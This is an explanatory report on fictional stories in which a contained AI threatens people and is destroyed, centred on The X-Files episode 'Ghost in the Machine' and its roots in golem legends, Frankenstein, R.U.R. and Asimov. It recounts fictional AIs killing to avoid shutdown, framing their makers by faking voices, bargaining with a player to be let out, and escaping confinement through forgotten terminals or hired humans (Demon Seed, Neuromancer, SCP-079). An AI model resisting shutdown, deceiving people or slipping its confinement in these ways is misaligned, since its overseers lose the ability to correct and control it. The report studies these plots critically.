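# Stories in which a character destroys a contained AI, and what they teach people about controlling AI

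## What happens in a story where a character destroys a contained AI?

This report uses "containment story" to mean a story in which an artificial intelligence (AI) confined to one place or system threatens people and a character sets out to destroy it. Writers have told such stories for decades in films, novels and television, and the same elements recur. "Ghost in the Machine", a 45-minute episode of the American series *The X-Files* that Fox first broadcast on 29 October 1993, includes nearly all of them.

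### The plot of "Ghost in the Machine"

*The X-Files* follows two FBI agents, Fox Mulder and Dana Scully, who investigate cases that seem to involve the paranormal. Mulder tends to accept paranormal explanations, which Scully usually doubts. Many episodes stand alone and introduce a new killer, creature or ghost, a format that fans and critics call "monster of the week". Alex Gansa and Howard Gordon wrote this episode, and Jerrold Freedman directed it.

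The story begins at the headquarters of Eurisko, a software company in Crystal City, Virginia. A computer named the Central Operating System, or COS, runs the building, including its doors, lifts, lights and cameras. Brad Wilczek, the company's founder, designed the COS, but Benjamin Drake, the chief executive, thinks it loses money. They quarrel and Wilczek walks out. That night Drake writes a memo proposing to shut the COS down, and the COS watches him through a security camera. It uses a telephone call to lure him into a bathroom, then locks the door. The lock rejects his card, and when he tries a manual override key, an electric shock kills him.

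Jerry Lamana, Mulder's former partner, asks the two agents for help with the case. On their first visit, the COS stalls their lift until Scully calls the front desk and gives her name, which the COS records. Scully later plays tapes of Wilczek's speeches and matches his voice to the call Drake took, so the founder becomes a suspect. The machine used the call to frame him, according to TV Obsessive's *The X-Files’ “Ghost in the Machine” Is a Solid ’90s Cyber Thriller* (2026). Wilczek finds he can no longer log in to his own system and drives to Eurisko, and Lamana follows to arrest him. The COS drops the lift with Lamana inside while Wilczek watches on the control room screens, unable to stop it.

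Wilczek confesses to the killings, but Mulder does not believe him. An informant known as Deep Throat tells Mulder that the COS is an AI and that the Department of Defense wants it. Mulder then visits Wilczek in jail, where Wilczek confirms that the system is self-aware and killed Drake to prevent the shutdown, according to the plot summary in Heathens of Television's *The X-Files, S1E7* (2017). Wilczek took the blame to keep his work away from the military. Mulder persuades him to write a virus that will destroy the system.

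Scully keeps suspecting Wilczek until she catches the COS reading files on her home computer over the telephone line. She joins Mulder at the Eurisko building, where the machine brings a gate down on their car, electrifies a door and nearly pulls Scully into a ventilation fan. Claude Peterson, the building's systems engineer, lets Mulder into the control room, then draws a gun on him because Peterson secretly works for the Defense Department. Scully arrives and holds Peterson off while Mulder loads the virus.

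The COS pleads as it fails. Goody and Mackay (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and the (post-)human in The X-Files*, transcribe its words as "don't do this Brad", followed by the name twice more and "why". The A.V. Club's *The X-Files* quotes "What are you doing, Brad?", and Lost in the Movies' *The X-Files* (2018) quotes "Goodbye, Brad". The lines could all belong to one speech. The COS addresses them all to Brad Wilczek, who is not in the room, rather than to Mulder, who is. All three sources also note a resemblance to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that an astronaut disconnects in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

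Deep Throat later assures Mulder that the virus left no trace of the program, and says the government is holding Wilczek at an undisclosed location. At Eurisko, Peterson has six hours to recover the system, after which his superiors want the hardware destroyed. A light on the mainframe comes back on as he vows to figure it out even if it kills him.

### AI, sentience and containment

Artificial intelligence is a loose name for computer systems that do things that would otherwise take human thought, such as holding a conversation or planning a task. The name dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Goody and Mackay report the complaint that definitions of it tend to be circular because they use human intelligence to explain the artificial kind. The episode's description of AI is simpler. Wilczek is famous for an "adaptive network", a machine that learns, which a line of dialogue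 quoted in AVNetwork's *‘It’s the Machine!'* calls "a computer that actually thinks".

A sentient being is one that can feel or experience. Fiction uses the word more loosely, for any machine that knows it exists or has its own aims, and "Ghost in the Machine" does the same. Mulder explains the killings by self-preservation, which he calls the primary instinct of all sentient beings. That may be true of animals, but something can protect itself without being sentient. A chess program defends its king without, as far as anyone supposes, dreading its loss, and a computer could likewise resist a shutdown without feeling anything. The episode shows the COS acting to keep itself running. Whether it feels anything is a separate question, which the script answers only through what characters say.

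Containment means limiting what an AI can reach or affect, for example by keeping it in one room or off a network. The COS's hardware is confined to one room, which the m0vie blog's *The X-Files* (2013) describes as a bare control room with four grey walls, a desk and a surprisingly small mainframe. But the COS controls every lock and lift in the building and has a telephone line to the outside, and most of the plot depends on its ability to act beyond that room.

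### The usual steps, and what each is for

The plot has seven steps: confinement, awakening, a threat of shutdown, violence, entry to the machine's room, destruction, and a hint that the machine survived.

Because the AI is confined to one place, the hero can go there to destroy it. Confinement also leaves the AI with few choices, since a mainframe that learns it will be cancelled cannot move elsewhere.

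When the AI becomes aware, the harm it causes becomes a crime instead of an accident. A detective story needs a culprit who meant to do harm, whereas a lift that falls because a cable snaps is a matter for engineers. In "Ghost in the Machine", the COS becomes aware before the first scene, and viewers only find that it can already understand a memo. The characters realise slowly that it is aware. Scully, whose job in the series is to doubt, is the last to accept this, and her change of mind shows the audience that the COS's awareness is no longer in question.

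The threat of shutdown provides the motive, and it means that a human acts first. Drake sees the memo as a budget decision and has no idea that anyone could take it as a death sentence.

Until Drake dies, the dispute over closing the COS is about money, and the founder wants to keep it running. The killings end this dispute, which might otherwise have continued. The second killing matters more, because Drake had threatened the system and a viewer might see his death as a kind of self-defence, whereas Lamana had only come to arrest Wilczek. After Lamana's death, no one still defends keeping the machine running for its own sake, and its maker writes the program that will erase it.

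Someone then has to get into the room and load the software. That is dull to film, and the m0vie blog's reviewer suspects that Peterson is in the script to supply a bigger ending than a man reaching for the off-switch. The gate, the electrified door and the fan also add drama, because they let a machine with no arms fight back. Lost in the Movies recognised the same race in "The General", an episode of the much older British series *The Prisoner* in which the hero sneaks into a headquarters to stop a computer, and in an episode of the Japanese animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*.

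One person ends the danger by destroying the COS, and the destruction gives the COS its longest moment as a character. It is also the least logical part of the story. The m0vie blog asks why such a clever computer doesn't simply refuse to run the virus. The script doesn't explain this, and probably couldn't have, because a machine that can frame its maker for murder should be able to reject a disk.

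The hint of survival is partly a convention of horror, a last fright before the credits. But it also affects the story's meaning, because the episode presents Mulder's action as right and then suggests that it may not have worked.

Not every containment story has all seven steps. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the designers of a defence computer try to regain control of it and fail, so it is never destroyed. Still, the outline is familiar enough for critics to joke about. *Reopening The X-Files* (2012) introduces "Kill Switch", a 1998 episode whose AI runs on a network, as the one about "the machine that got smart and then got even".

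### Neighbouring plots

The best-known stories of dangerous machines are about robot uprisings rather than contained AIs. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers kill most of humanity. The *Terminator* and *Matrix* films and both versions of *Battlestar Galactica* also set people against large numbers of machines. Those machines can move, and there are too many of them for destroying one to matter, so the humans need an army or an escape route. In a containment story, the humans need to get into the place where the AI is kept, which makes controlling AI look like a task for one brave person with the right tool.

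Many other fictional AIs are friendly. The android Data in *Star Trek* serves as an officer with humans, and audiences aren't meant to want him wiped. Some of these characters are as fixed in place as the COS. Mike, in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), is a computer installation that runs equipment on the Moon, and the narrator considers him his best friend. An explosion ends Mike's mind near the end of the book, and readers are meant to see this as a loss.

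*WarGames* (1983) is more of a borderline case. Its military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, but stops when it works out that neither side can win. A story about a confined and dangerous machine can therefore end with the machine learning something instead of being destroyed.

### How the episode makes the machine a menace

"Ghost in the Machine" could have presented much the same events with more sympathy for the COS, as a new mind that panics when it reads that its owners plan to end it. Several storytelling choices discourage the audience from seeing it that way.

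One is how the machine appears. The COS has no face. Viewers know it by the cameras it uses to watch people, each with a glowing red light. Goody and Mackay trace this image to *2001* and to *Demon Seed*, a 1977 film about a computer that imprisons its creator's wife. The audience often sees the human characters as the machine does, as small figures on a security monitor. Freedman also tilts the camera through much of the episode, by almost thirty degrees according to the m0vie blog, so that the building looks wrong.

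The order of events matters at least as much. The COS kills Drake before it speaks as itself, and the voice it puts on the telephone to trap him is Wilczek's. Its first conversation as itself comes later, when Wilczek discovers a voice synthesiser he never installed and the system tells him that it now decides his level of access. According to AVNetwork's column, the machine says "Program executed" when Lamana's lift falls. It asks for something only at the very end, when the virus is already running. If the COS had answered Drake's memo with an objection, the episode would have opened with a negotiation.

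Goody and Mackay point out that both agents call the COS a "machine" throughout. At the climax Mulder goes further and says, "The machine's a monster, Scully." The format of the series already encouraged viewers to see it that way, since an AI that fills the same role as the previous week's ghost will look like a creature for the heroes to defeat.

The script complicates this picture by making the government a threat too. Wilczek fears it more than he fears the COS, and he compares himself to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb. Wilczek says Oppenheimer's mistake was sharing his work with an immoral government. When Mulder asks what else he could have done, Deep Throat tells him nothing, unless he was willing to let the technology survive. The m0vie blog's review takes this as the episode's grim moral, but Deep Throat's answer also narrows the choice considerably.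 Giant Freakin Robot's *Terrible X-Files Episode Actually Predicted The Future* groups the characters' responses to AI into three: exploring it, weaponising it or destroying it. Nobody tries to cut the COS off from the lifts and locks and leave it running while people study it. Because the Pentagon is after the COS, the script hardly leaves room for that option, and destruction comes to look like the only responsible course.

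### Reception

The first broadcast reached 5.6 million American households. Opinion has been divided since. *Entertainment Weekly* gave the episode a D+ in 1996 and complained that it borrowed from *2001* without acknowledgment. Awards Daily's *X-Files Flashback* calls it the series' "first real dud" and finds the COS too feeble to be frightening. The A.V. Club's reviewer gave it a B− and defended it, but expected to be in a minority. TV Obsessive calls it excellent, and *The Guardian* included it in a 2013 list of the 13 best episodes.

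Gansa and Gordon have said that they were "not computer literate" and that this hurt the script. The A.V. Club's review says that few people understood computers in the early 1990s, and that the episode draws on a fear of technology that comes from not knowing how it works. The COS therefore has whatever powers each scene needs. These powers are better evidence of what the writers expected an audience to accept than of what anyone in 1993 thought a building's computer could do.

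Gordon has been among the story's harshest critics. In an interview quoted by the m0vie blog, he regrets that it held few or no surprises and says it felt "a little by-the-numbers". The first-time viewer at Lost in the Movies didn't see the ending coming, and suspected Lamana until the lift began to move. But Gordon's complaint is fair, because he and Gansa knew little about computers and fell back on an existing plot.

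## Where did the plot come from, and why is it so often set in an office building?

The plot that Gansa and Gordon fell back on is much older than computers. Storytellers had long described artificial servants that get out of hand, and ways of stopping them. The office setting dates from the 1950s, when a "thinking machine" became something a company might own.

### The golem and its off-switch

The idea of beating a machine by finding its weak point is very old. In the *Argonautica*, a poem of the third century BCE, Apollonius of Rhodes describes Talos, a bronze giant tied to the island of Crete, which he guards. The sorceress Medea arrives by ship and kills him by exploiting a weak spot at his ankle. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) treats Talos as an early model of an artificial agent with limited freedom, a duty to protect and one critical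 vulnerability. But Talos never turns on the people he guards, and he is killed while protecting them.

The golem is closer to the modern plot. In medieval Jewish mysticism, a golem was a silent man whom a sage made from clay and brought to life with a Hebrew incantation. The sage hoped to learn something about divine creation and gave the golem no chores. *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021) traces the familiar story to a letter by the Christian German poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674. In Arnold's version, Jews make golems to help with housework. Each golem wears an amulet with the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", and grows a little every day. Once it is stronger than its makers, they remove the first letter, which leaves *met*, "death". A Polish rabbi named Elias waits until his golem is so tall that he can hardly reach the amulet, and when he tries to stop it, the golem falls over and crushes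 him.

The golem story is about a kill switch that works only while somebody can safely reach it. Later versions differ in how much the maker suffers. In an eighteenth-century version by Rabbi Jacob Emden, the golem merely slaps its maker. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* retells a version in which Rabbi Loew of Prague forgets to put his golem to rest before the Sabbath, and it rampages until he tears the name of God out of its mouth.

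Gelbin doubts the common assumption that any of this comes from a centuries-old Yiddish folk tradition. Christian writers, some of them hostile, shaped much of it. Johann Jakob Schudt retold the story in 1714 as evidence of Jewish sorcery. The lesson about a reckless maker therefore began, at least in part, as an accusation against Jews.

### Frankenstein and *Erewhon*

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life with no way to switch him off, and runs away from him at once. The creature teaches himself to speak and read, meets rejection everywhere, and asks Victor for a companion. Victor agrees, but then worries that she may not be as compliant as he hopes and that the two creatures may have children. He tears her apart before she is alive, while the first creature watches. The creature, who has already killed Victor's young brother, then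 kills his best friend and his bride.

An Aberystwyth University essay on *Frankenstein* stresses that the creature becomes dangerous because his maker abandons him. The film versions added the criminal brain, the laboratory switch, the random rampage and the monster's reassuring final death, which turned a story about neglect into one about a creature that is bad from the start. The containment story took more from the films, but it kept the unfinished companion from the novel. Victor destroys her for what she might do, and this brings on violence that he might otherwise have avoided. Drake's memo about closing the COS has the same effect in "Ghost in the Machine".

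The English writer Samuel Butler extended the fear from one creature to all machinery. In June 1863 he published an article, "Darwin among the Machines", in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine while they still could. In a preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled that this article was the part of the book he wrote first.

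The country in *Erewhon* has followed the article's advice. A professor there wrote a book arguing that machines would supplant the human race, and he persuaded his compatriots to destroy every machine that had not been in use for more than 271 years. They settled on that figure after a long argument over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen liked, which turned out to be slightly too new. The Erewhonians also banned new inventions, and anyone who breaks the ban is legally considered to have typhus, which they treat as a serious crime.

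Butler is joking, though it isn't always clear whom he is mocking. In *Erewhon*, unlike in the golem stories or *Frankenstein*, a whole society gets rid of machines that have done nothing wrong, because of what their descendants might become. Frank Herbert used a more violent version in *Dune* (1965), whose characters look back on the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against thinking machines. In most containment stories, by contrast, the machine kills someone first, and one person then deals with it.

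### A company product, and Asimov's complaint

The office first appears in Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which opens in the central office of a robot factory on an island. The stage directions call for maps of shipping routes, an expensive Turkish carpet and placards advertising robots as the cheapest labour. Domin, the manager, tells a visitor that making artificial workers is the same as making petrol engines. He says that an engine shouldn't have tassels and that a working machine has no need to play the piano or feel happy.

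Čapek knew the legend. In an interview that Gelbin quotes, he called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production". Mass production changes the story a good deal. The rabbi wanted help around the house and Victor wanted knowledge, but Domin's company sells labour to customers all over the world. Removing a letter won't stop a revolt on that scale. Nobody can unplug the robots either, because they are biological rather than mechanical, as *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* points out. Critics often read the play as a slave revolt, but it is also about managers who can't stop filling orders.

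By the 1930s this plot had become a formula. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov grew bored of reading it in that decade's magazines. In an introduction that the University of Michigan quotes, he complained that robots "were created and destroyed their creator", and he called this a "dull hundred-times-told tale". He named the attitude behind it the Frankenstein complex, which he defined as an unreasoning human fear of robots.

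Asimov objected on engineering grounds that a robot's makers would build in protection, as people do with other things they make. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, he wrote. From 1939 he wrote stories about robots that help people, and in 1942 he set out his Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to harm a human, and the second requires it to obey humans unless that would cause harm. Self-preservation, the COS's motive for murder, comes third, and a robot must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

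The safety-valve argument is a good reply to the claim that robots must turn on their makers. It is a weaker reason for confidence, because it assumes that somebody knows how to make the valve. The designer of a pressure cooker can measure pressure, but it is much harder to specify "harm" so that a machine will recognise it in every situation. Asimov's stories depend on this difficulty, and he was grateful for the ambiguity in the laws because it kept giving him plots. Kanta Dihal, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, says there would be no story if the laws worked perfectly.

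Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) is a containment story of sorts. A giant government computer named Multivac predicts crimes. Officials discover a plot to destroy it, and the plotter turns out to be Multivac itself, which is tired of carrying everyone's problems and wants to die.

### Computers that filled a room

Unlike golems and robots, early electronic computers stayed where their builders put them, and they took up a lot of space. WEIZAC, which the Weizmann Institute in Israel completed in 1955, filled a large auditorium, according to the National Library of Israel, and cost about a fifth of the institute's annual budget. In 1948 IBM installed a huge calculator on the ground floor of its Manhattan headquarters, where people could watch it through the windows from the street.

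Very few people encountered a computer outside an institution. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) puts the number of computers in the United States at roughly 5,400 at the start of the 1960s and more than 74,000 by 1970, which was still only about one for every 2,700 Americans. The public instead knew computers through the metaphor of a brain. In 1949 the consultant Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, the first popular book on electronic computers, and magazines took up the idea. *Collier's* asked readers whether a mechanical brain could replace them.

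Science fiction changed as computers did. Goody and Mackay describe how sentient supercomputers joined the older robots and androids in the mid-twentieth century. Philip K. Dick published "The Great C" in 1953 and *Vulcan's Hammer* in 1960, and Multivac first appeared in 1955. The cruellest of these machines is probably AM, in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), which began as a Cold War computer, killed nearly everyone, and keeps five people alive to torture them.

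Putting the mind in a mainframe changed the possible plots. A golem can walk to its victims, but a computer has to bring its victims to it or reach them through other equipment. A mainframe also needs electricity, cooling, operators and a floor strong enough to hold it. Somebody has to pay for all this, so the machine in the story has an owner as well as a maker.

People at the time noticed the resemblance to the older golem legend. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). The following year Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, spoke at the dedication of WEIZAC's successor, which the institute had named Golem Aleph at his suggestion. He observed that the golem of Prague had grown, while engineers expected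 to make the new one smaller. He ended by asking the computer and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

### *Desk Set* and "The War Machines"

*Desk Set* (1957) is a romantic comedy set in an office building, where the staff expect the worst from a room-sized computer. Spencer Tracy plays Richard Sumner, an efficiency expert who comes to install the computer in a broadcasting network's reference library. Its name, EMERAC, is an obvious play on UNIVAC, which History of Information's *The Movie "Desk Set", Satirizing the Role of Automation in Eliminating Jobs* calls the best-known computer of the day. Katharine Hepburn plays Bunny Watson, who runs the library and assumes that Sumner wants to replace her and her colleagues.

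Her fears seem to come true when a second computer, in the payroll department, dismisses the entire research staff, along with the head of the network and Sumner, who isn't on the payroll. The dismissals are a mistake, and the librarians keep their jobs. EMERAC also malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and a hairpin is enough to fix it. Sumner then proposes marriage through the computer's keyboard, which USC's *Desk Set (1957)* calls a cinematic first.

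IBM helped sponsor the film and supplied the equipment on the set. Ensmenger describes it as part of a public relations campaign that the company had been running since the early 1950s to persuade people that computers would not take over. He also notes that the payroll department in the film already has its computer, and nobody mentions what happened to the people who used to work there.

Early computers seem to have caused few of the layoffs that viewers feared. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by the historian Charles Yood, who cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies. Of 2,800 employees affected by the arrival of a large computer, only nine were laid off. Yood thinks the number is a bit misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments or waited for female employees to leave when they married or became pregnant. Ensmenger agrees that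 computers rarely displaced workers on a large scale, and finds that most of the resistance came from managers, who saw the computer becoming a tool of managerial control. That makes the COS's choice of first victim less strange than it looks, since the person who runs a company may have the most to fear from a machine that can run it.

Nine years after *Desk Set*, the BBC used a similar machine as a villain. "The War Machines", a four-part *Doctor Who* story from the summer of 1966, takes place in and around London's Post Office Tower, which had opened to the public weeks before. A computer called WOTAN sits at the top of the tower, and its designer plans to connect it to others around the world. WOTAN concludes that humans are holding back progress. It takes control of people's minds, partly by telephone, and makes them build armed mobile machines in London warehouses. The Doctor, a time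 traveller, captures one of these machines, reprograms it and sends it up the tower to destroy WOTAN.

The tower was a good choice because it carried telephone and television signals, so a computer in a single room there could plausibly reach the whole city. WOTAN also becomes the boss and works its human staff to exhaustion, contrary to the promise in *Desk Set* that computers would never do this.

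### The building as a body, and the machine in the basement

In Philip Kerr's novel *Gridiron* (1995), the building and the machine are practically the same thing. A team of architects has built an automated office block in Los Angeles for the Yu Corporation. Its computer system, Abraham, runs the lifts and toilets, greets visitors with holograms and records their voices so they can give it orders. Abraham can replicate itself, and before the tenants move in it begins to create a successor, Isaac. Two programmers delete Isaac, one of them reluctantly, but they do not know about another program, Ishmael, which escapes deletion by merging with a video game. Ishmael mistakes the people in the building for players it must kill before time runs out.

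The names come from Genesis, in which Abraham nearly sacrifices his son Isaac and sends another son, Ishmael, away. As in "Ghost in the Machine", the police first suspect a human, in this case one of the protesters outside. But once the doors lock, the characters are trapped inside the building that threatens them and have to find a way out. Nobody defeats Ishmael, and the program has already emailed itself elsewhere by the time the game ends and the building destroys itself, moments after the last survivors leave.

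In the film *Eagle Eye* (2008), a secret intelligence computer called ARIIA is housed beneath the Pentagon. It advises against a military strike because it is not sure the target is the right man. The president orders the strike anyway, and retaliatory attacks on Americans follow. ARIIA decides that the government has become a danger to the people and sets out to kill the president and most of those in line to succeed him. It uses phones, cameras, traffic signals and trains to force two strangers to help. An Air Force investigator and an officer destroy it in its chamber. The defence secretary, whom ARIIA had meant to spare, then advises against building another.

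Organisations put a machine in a lobby or on a top floor to show it off, but a machine in a secret basement has been kept from the public, so discovering it also exposes its owner. ARIIA even has a reasonable complaint, since the president ignored its sound advice, but the film undercuts that complaint by having it plan a massacre.

### Employers, surveillance and blame

An office building suits this plot because its owner already has a good deal of power over the people inside. Cameras record them, access cards limit which doors they can open, and someone they may never have met controls the lifts and the temperature. It is fairly common for employees to learn they have lost their jobs when their cards stop working. Goody and Mackay relate "Ghost in the Machine" to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which guards could watch inmates without the inmates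 knowing. The COS hardly needs to seize any of the building's equipment, because the company installed it and gave the COS control of it.

When the story is set in a company, more people share the blame than in the older stories. The rabbi and Victor Frankenstein are each responsible for what they made, while in *R.U.R.* a whole company and its customers are at fault. Goody and Mackay read "Ghost in the Machine" as assigning guilt according to a popular history of computing, in which idealists from the Californian counterculture invent things that big business and the military then take over. So Wilczek, who followed the rock band the Grateful Dead and started Eurisko in his parents' garage, can remain sympathetic.

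But stories like these can also give audiences a murderous machine to blame, which draws attention away from the owners who gave one untested system control of every lock.

### Attacks on real computer centres

People have broken into real computer rooms and wrecked what they found. The best-known case took place at Sir George Williams University in Montreal, now part of Concordia University. In 1968 six Caribbean students accused a biology lecturer of marking Black students unfairly. Many students thought the university was mishandling the complaint, and on 29 January 1969 a large group occupied the computer centre on the ninth floor of its main building. On 11 February, after a possible settlement collapsed, riot police moved in. Students threw punch cards out of the windows, and a fire destroyed the centre. Who started the fire is still disputed. Police arrested 97 people, and the damage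 came to about two million Canadian dollars. Concordia apologised in 2022 for the university's handling of the affair.

In May 1970, during protests against the Vietnam War, demonstrators at New York University seized a computer belonging to the US Atomic Energy Commission. They demanded $100,000 towards bail for a jailed member of the Black Panthers. When they left, they lit a fuse to home-made firebombs, but mathematicians from the university put it out in time.

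The French group CLODO opposed computing itself. Its name was a slang word for a tramp, and the letters stood for a "committee for liquidating or subverting computers". From April 1980 to 1983 it attacked computer companies and offices around Toulouse, starting with Philips and CII-Honeywell-Bull. Its members said they worked in computing and so knew its dangers. They believed the powerful used computers to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. When they burned the offices of the American company Sperry in 1983, they left a slogan about the US invasion of Grenada.

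These people attacked computers because of who owned them or what the owners did with them, and at Sir George Williams in Montreal the machines were mainly a way to pressure the university. None of the attackers thought the computer was a mind or was planning anything. There is no good evidence that the attacks inspired the fiction, and the Sir George Williams occupation cannot have inspired WOTAN or HAL, because both came before it.

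### Old fears or new offices?

Many scholars treat the plot as the latest form of an old worry about losing control of what we make. *From Homer to HAL* surveys some 3,000 years of stories and finds that many are about control, with AI either as a tool that people cannot master or as one that acquires its own aims and turns on them. The essay from Aberystwyth University connects *Frankenstein* to stories of forbidden knowledge, such as Prometheus stealing fire and Adam and Eve eating from the tree. *A.I. and popular imagination* also traces the plot to the awe and dread that powerful technology has long inspired, especially in America, and to the creepiness of a thing that seems neither alive nor lifeless.

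*Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, reports that dangerous robots are more popular in Western fiction than in Japanese fiction, where robots may also fight on the human side. A book extract in Big Think (2025) argues that some worries about technology are universal, and cites the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text that warns against "clever machines". The example is weaker than it sounds. In the best-known of these warnings, a gardener refuses to use a device for lifting water because he thinks it would corrupt his heart, not because he fears losing control of the device.

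The bigger problem with the long history is that it cannot explain the office setting. People had told stories about disobedient creations for centuries without putting one on the top floor of a company headquarters. The history of work is more useful here. Ensmenger and Yood show that computers reached the public as office equipment, that efficiency experts came with them, and that the workers those experts studied had reason to be suspicious. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* summarises a view from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon that offers a way to connect the two explanations. He thought people fear robots because they only know how to treat machines as slaves.

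The Cold War better explains the machines in bunkers. From the late 1950s the US Air Force ran SAGE, an air defence network, from more than twenty windowless concrete buildings, each containing an enormous IBM computer. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards connects such systems to a Cold War dream of watching and controlling the globe from a central point, and he traces that dream in films about computers. AM, Colossus and ARIIA fit his account well, but EMERAC doesn't, and the COS fits only once the Defense Department seeks it out.

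These are interpretations, and nobody has tested them against each other. The rebellion and the regret probably come from the old stories, and the room, the owner and the cameras from the office and the Cold War. That doesn't explain why Gansa and Gordon put their computer in a locked room at headquarters in 1993, when computers had shrunk, much as Scholem predicted, and Scully had one at home. They may have been copying older films, but they also needed somewhere for Mulder to take the disk.

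## How do the stories confine the machine, and why does confinement fail?

The COS already ran the building around the room where Mulder takes the disk, so the room hardly confined it. Other stories confine their machines more securely, with locked doors, keepers, rules or police. Most of the machines get past these barriers, usually because a person helps.

### Five ways to confine a machine

The simplest way to confine a machine is to lock it in a room. In *Ex Machina* (2014), which Alex Garland wrote and directed, a robot named Ava lives in a sealed apartment inside her maker's remote house. Unlike most machines in containment stories, Ava can walk, so her maker relies on locked doors to contain her.

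Some stories cut the computer off from all outside connections because it might escape through a cable. One example is SCP-079, from the SCP Foundation, a body of web fiction that volunteers write as the files of a secret organisation that captures and locks up dangerous oddities. The file, which Snarlax (2021) reposted on a gaming forum as *SCP-079*, describes a home computer from 1978 on which a student tried to write a program that would keep improving itself. He lost interest and left the computer plugged in in his garage for five years, and at some point it became sentient. The Foundation now keeps it in a double-locked room, powers it with its own batteries and solar panels, and forbids anyone to connect it to a telephone line, a network or a wall socket. The machine always remembers that it wants to escape, though it can otherwise remember only about a day at a time.

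In the fan-made game *SCP – Containment Breach*, somebody gives the computer direct access to most of the building's systems while the staff are dealing with another escape, according to the SCP – Containment Breach Wiki. The player can later switch off the computer's control of the doors. It then offers to unlock a way out if the player switches that control back on.

A human guard can also decide what the machine may have. In *Demon Seed* (1977), a film based on a Dean Koontz novel, the computer Proteus IV asks its designer, Alex Harris, for more equipment. Harris can refuse, and he can switch off the link it speaks through.

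Built-in rules are meant to make guards unnecessary. Asimov's laws are the famous example, but Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a harsher one. Its robots must serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They follow this rule exactly as their maker instructed, and they end up confining people by stopping them from doing anything that carries even a small risk of injury. The robots give those who remain unhappy medical treatment that makes them content.

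In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the Turing police limit how intelligent an AI may become. The cleverest AIs are "as smart as the Turing heat is willing to let 'em get", in a line quoted in *NEUROMANCER by William Gibson* (Shepherd, 2011). An AI may work hard and even earn something for itself, but the police will wipe it if it starts to make itself smarter. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, says, "Every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead".

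In the passage, which Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025) reproduces at greater length, the Flatline also raises a problem for the police. He can't see how anyone would tell a move by the company that owns an AI from a move the AI makes on its own. Wintermute, the AI in question, exploits this. It is half of a larger mind designed by its owners, the Tessier-Ashpool family, and it wants to merge with the other half. It cannot do so alone, because a person has to speak a password at a terminal inside the family's home. Wintermute therefore builds a new personality for a mentally shattered soldier and uses him to hire a hacker named Case and a bodyguard named Molly, who break in for it.

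In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the police arrest Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". The novelist Rudy Rucker, rereading the book in 2023, found the charge comical, because a scientist sacked for unshackling a company's program would have another job the next day. In the novel, the police fail because Wintermute, the AI that Case is helping to free, kills the arresting officers.

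### The forgotten terminal in *Demon Seed*

Within days of going online, Proteus finds a treatment for leukaemia. It then asks Harris for a new terminal so that it can study human beings. He refuses. It asks when he will let it "out of this box", and he switches off the communications link.

But this ends only the conversation. Proteus is still running in the laboratory, and it restarts the link itself and looks for an unused terminal. It finds one in Harris's house, where he has put computers in charge of the doors, the windows and much else. The basement workshop also has a robot arm on a motorised wheelchair. Proteus takes over all of this without alerting anyone, then closes the shutters, locks the doors and traps Harris's estranged wife, Susan, inside.

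Walter Gabler, a colleague of Harris's, comes to check on Susan. Proteus shows him a synthetic image of her and uses her voice to tell him that all is well. Gabler leaves but becomes suspicious and returns, and Proteus kills him with a machine it has built in the basement. His first visit fails as a check because he relies on equipment that Proteus controls instead of seeing Susan in person.

Proteus wants a child who will carry its mind in a form that people will have to accept. It threatens and pressures Susan until she stops resisting, and then impregnates her. By the time its sponsors notice it using a telescope array without permission and decide to shut it down, the child has been born. Proteus destroys itself before they can act, and the child, who looks like the Harrises' dead daughter, says "I'm alive" in the computer's voice.

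Confinement fails here because the guard has forgotten about a connection. Harris is strict at work because he thinks of Proteus as dangerous, but he thinks of his home computers as appliances and is careless with them. His refusal would have worked if the system had been limited to the laboratory, but he had extended it to his home for convenience. "Ghost in the Machine" uses the same idea on a smaller scale when the COS reads files on Scully's home computer.

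The film is less convincing about what follows. Proteus needs only a terminal and a basement workshop to build a killing machine and engineer a human embryo, so any gap in its confinement would presumably have been enough. John Pym, reviewing the film for *The Monthly Film Bulletin* in 1977, thought it would have been better with a more sympathetic computer to contrast with the people who made it. That might also have made Harris's refusal more interesting. A machine that has just found a treatment for leukaemia has some claim to study the human body, and Harris could have let it do so under supervision. But because the film makes Proteus a rapist, few viewers will wish Harris had agreed.

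### The visitor in *Ex Machina*

Ava's maker, Nathan Bateman, runs a search engine company. He invites one of his programmers, Caleb Smith, to spend a week at the house and judge whether Ava really thinks and is conscious. Caleb knows from the start that she is a machine, and the test is whether he can still relate to her as a person.

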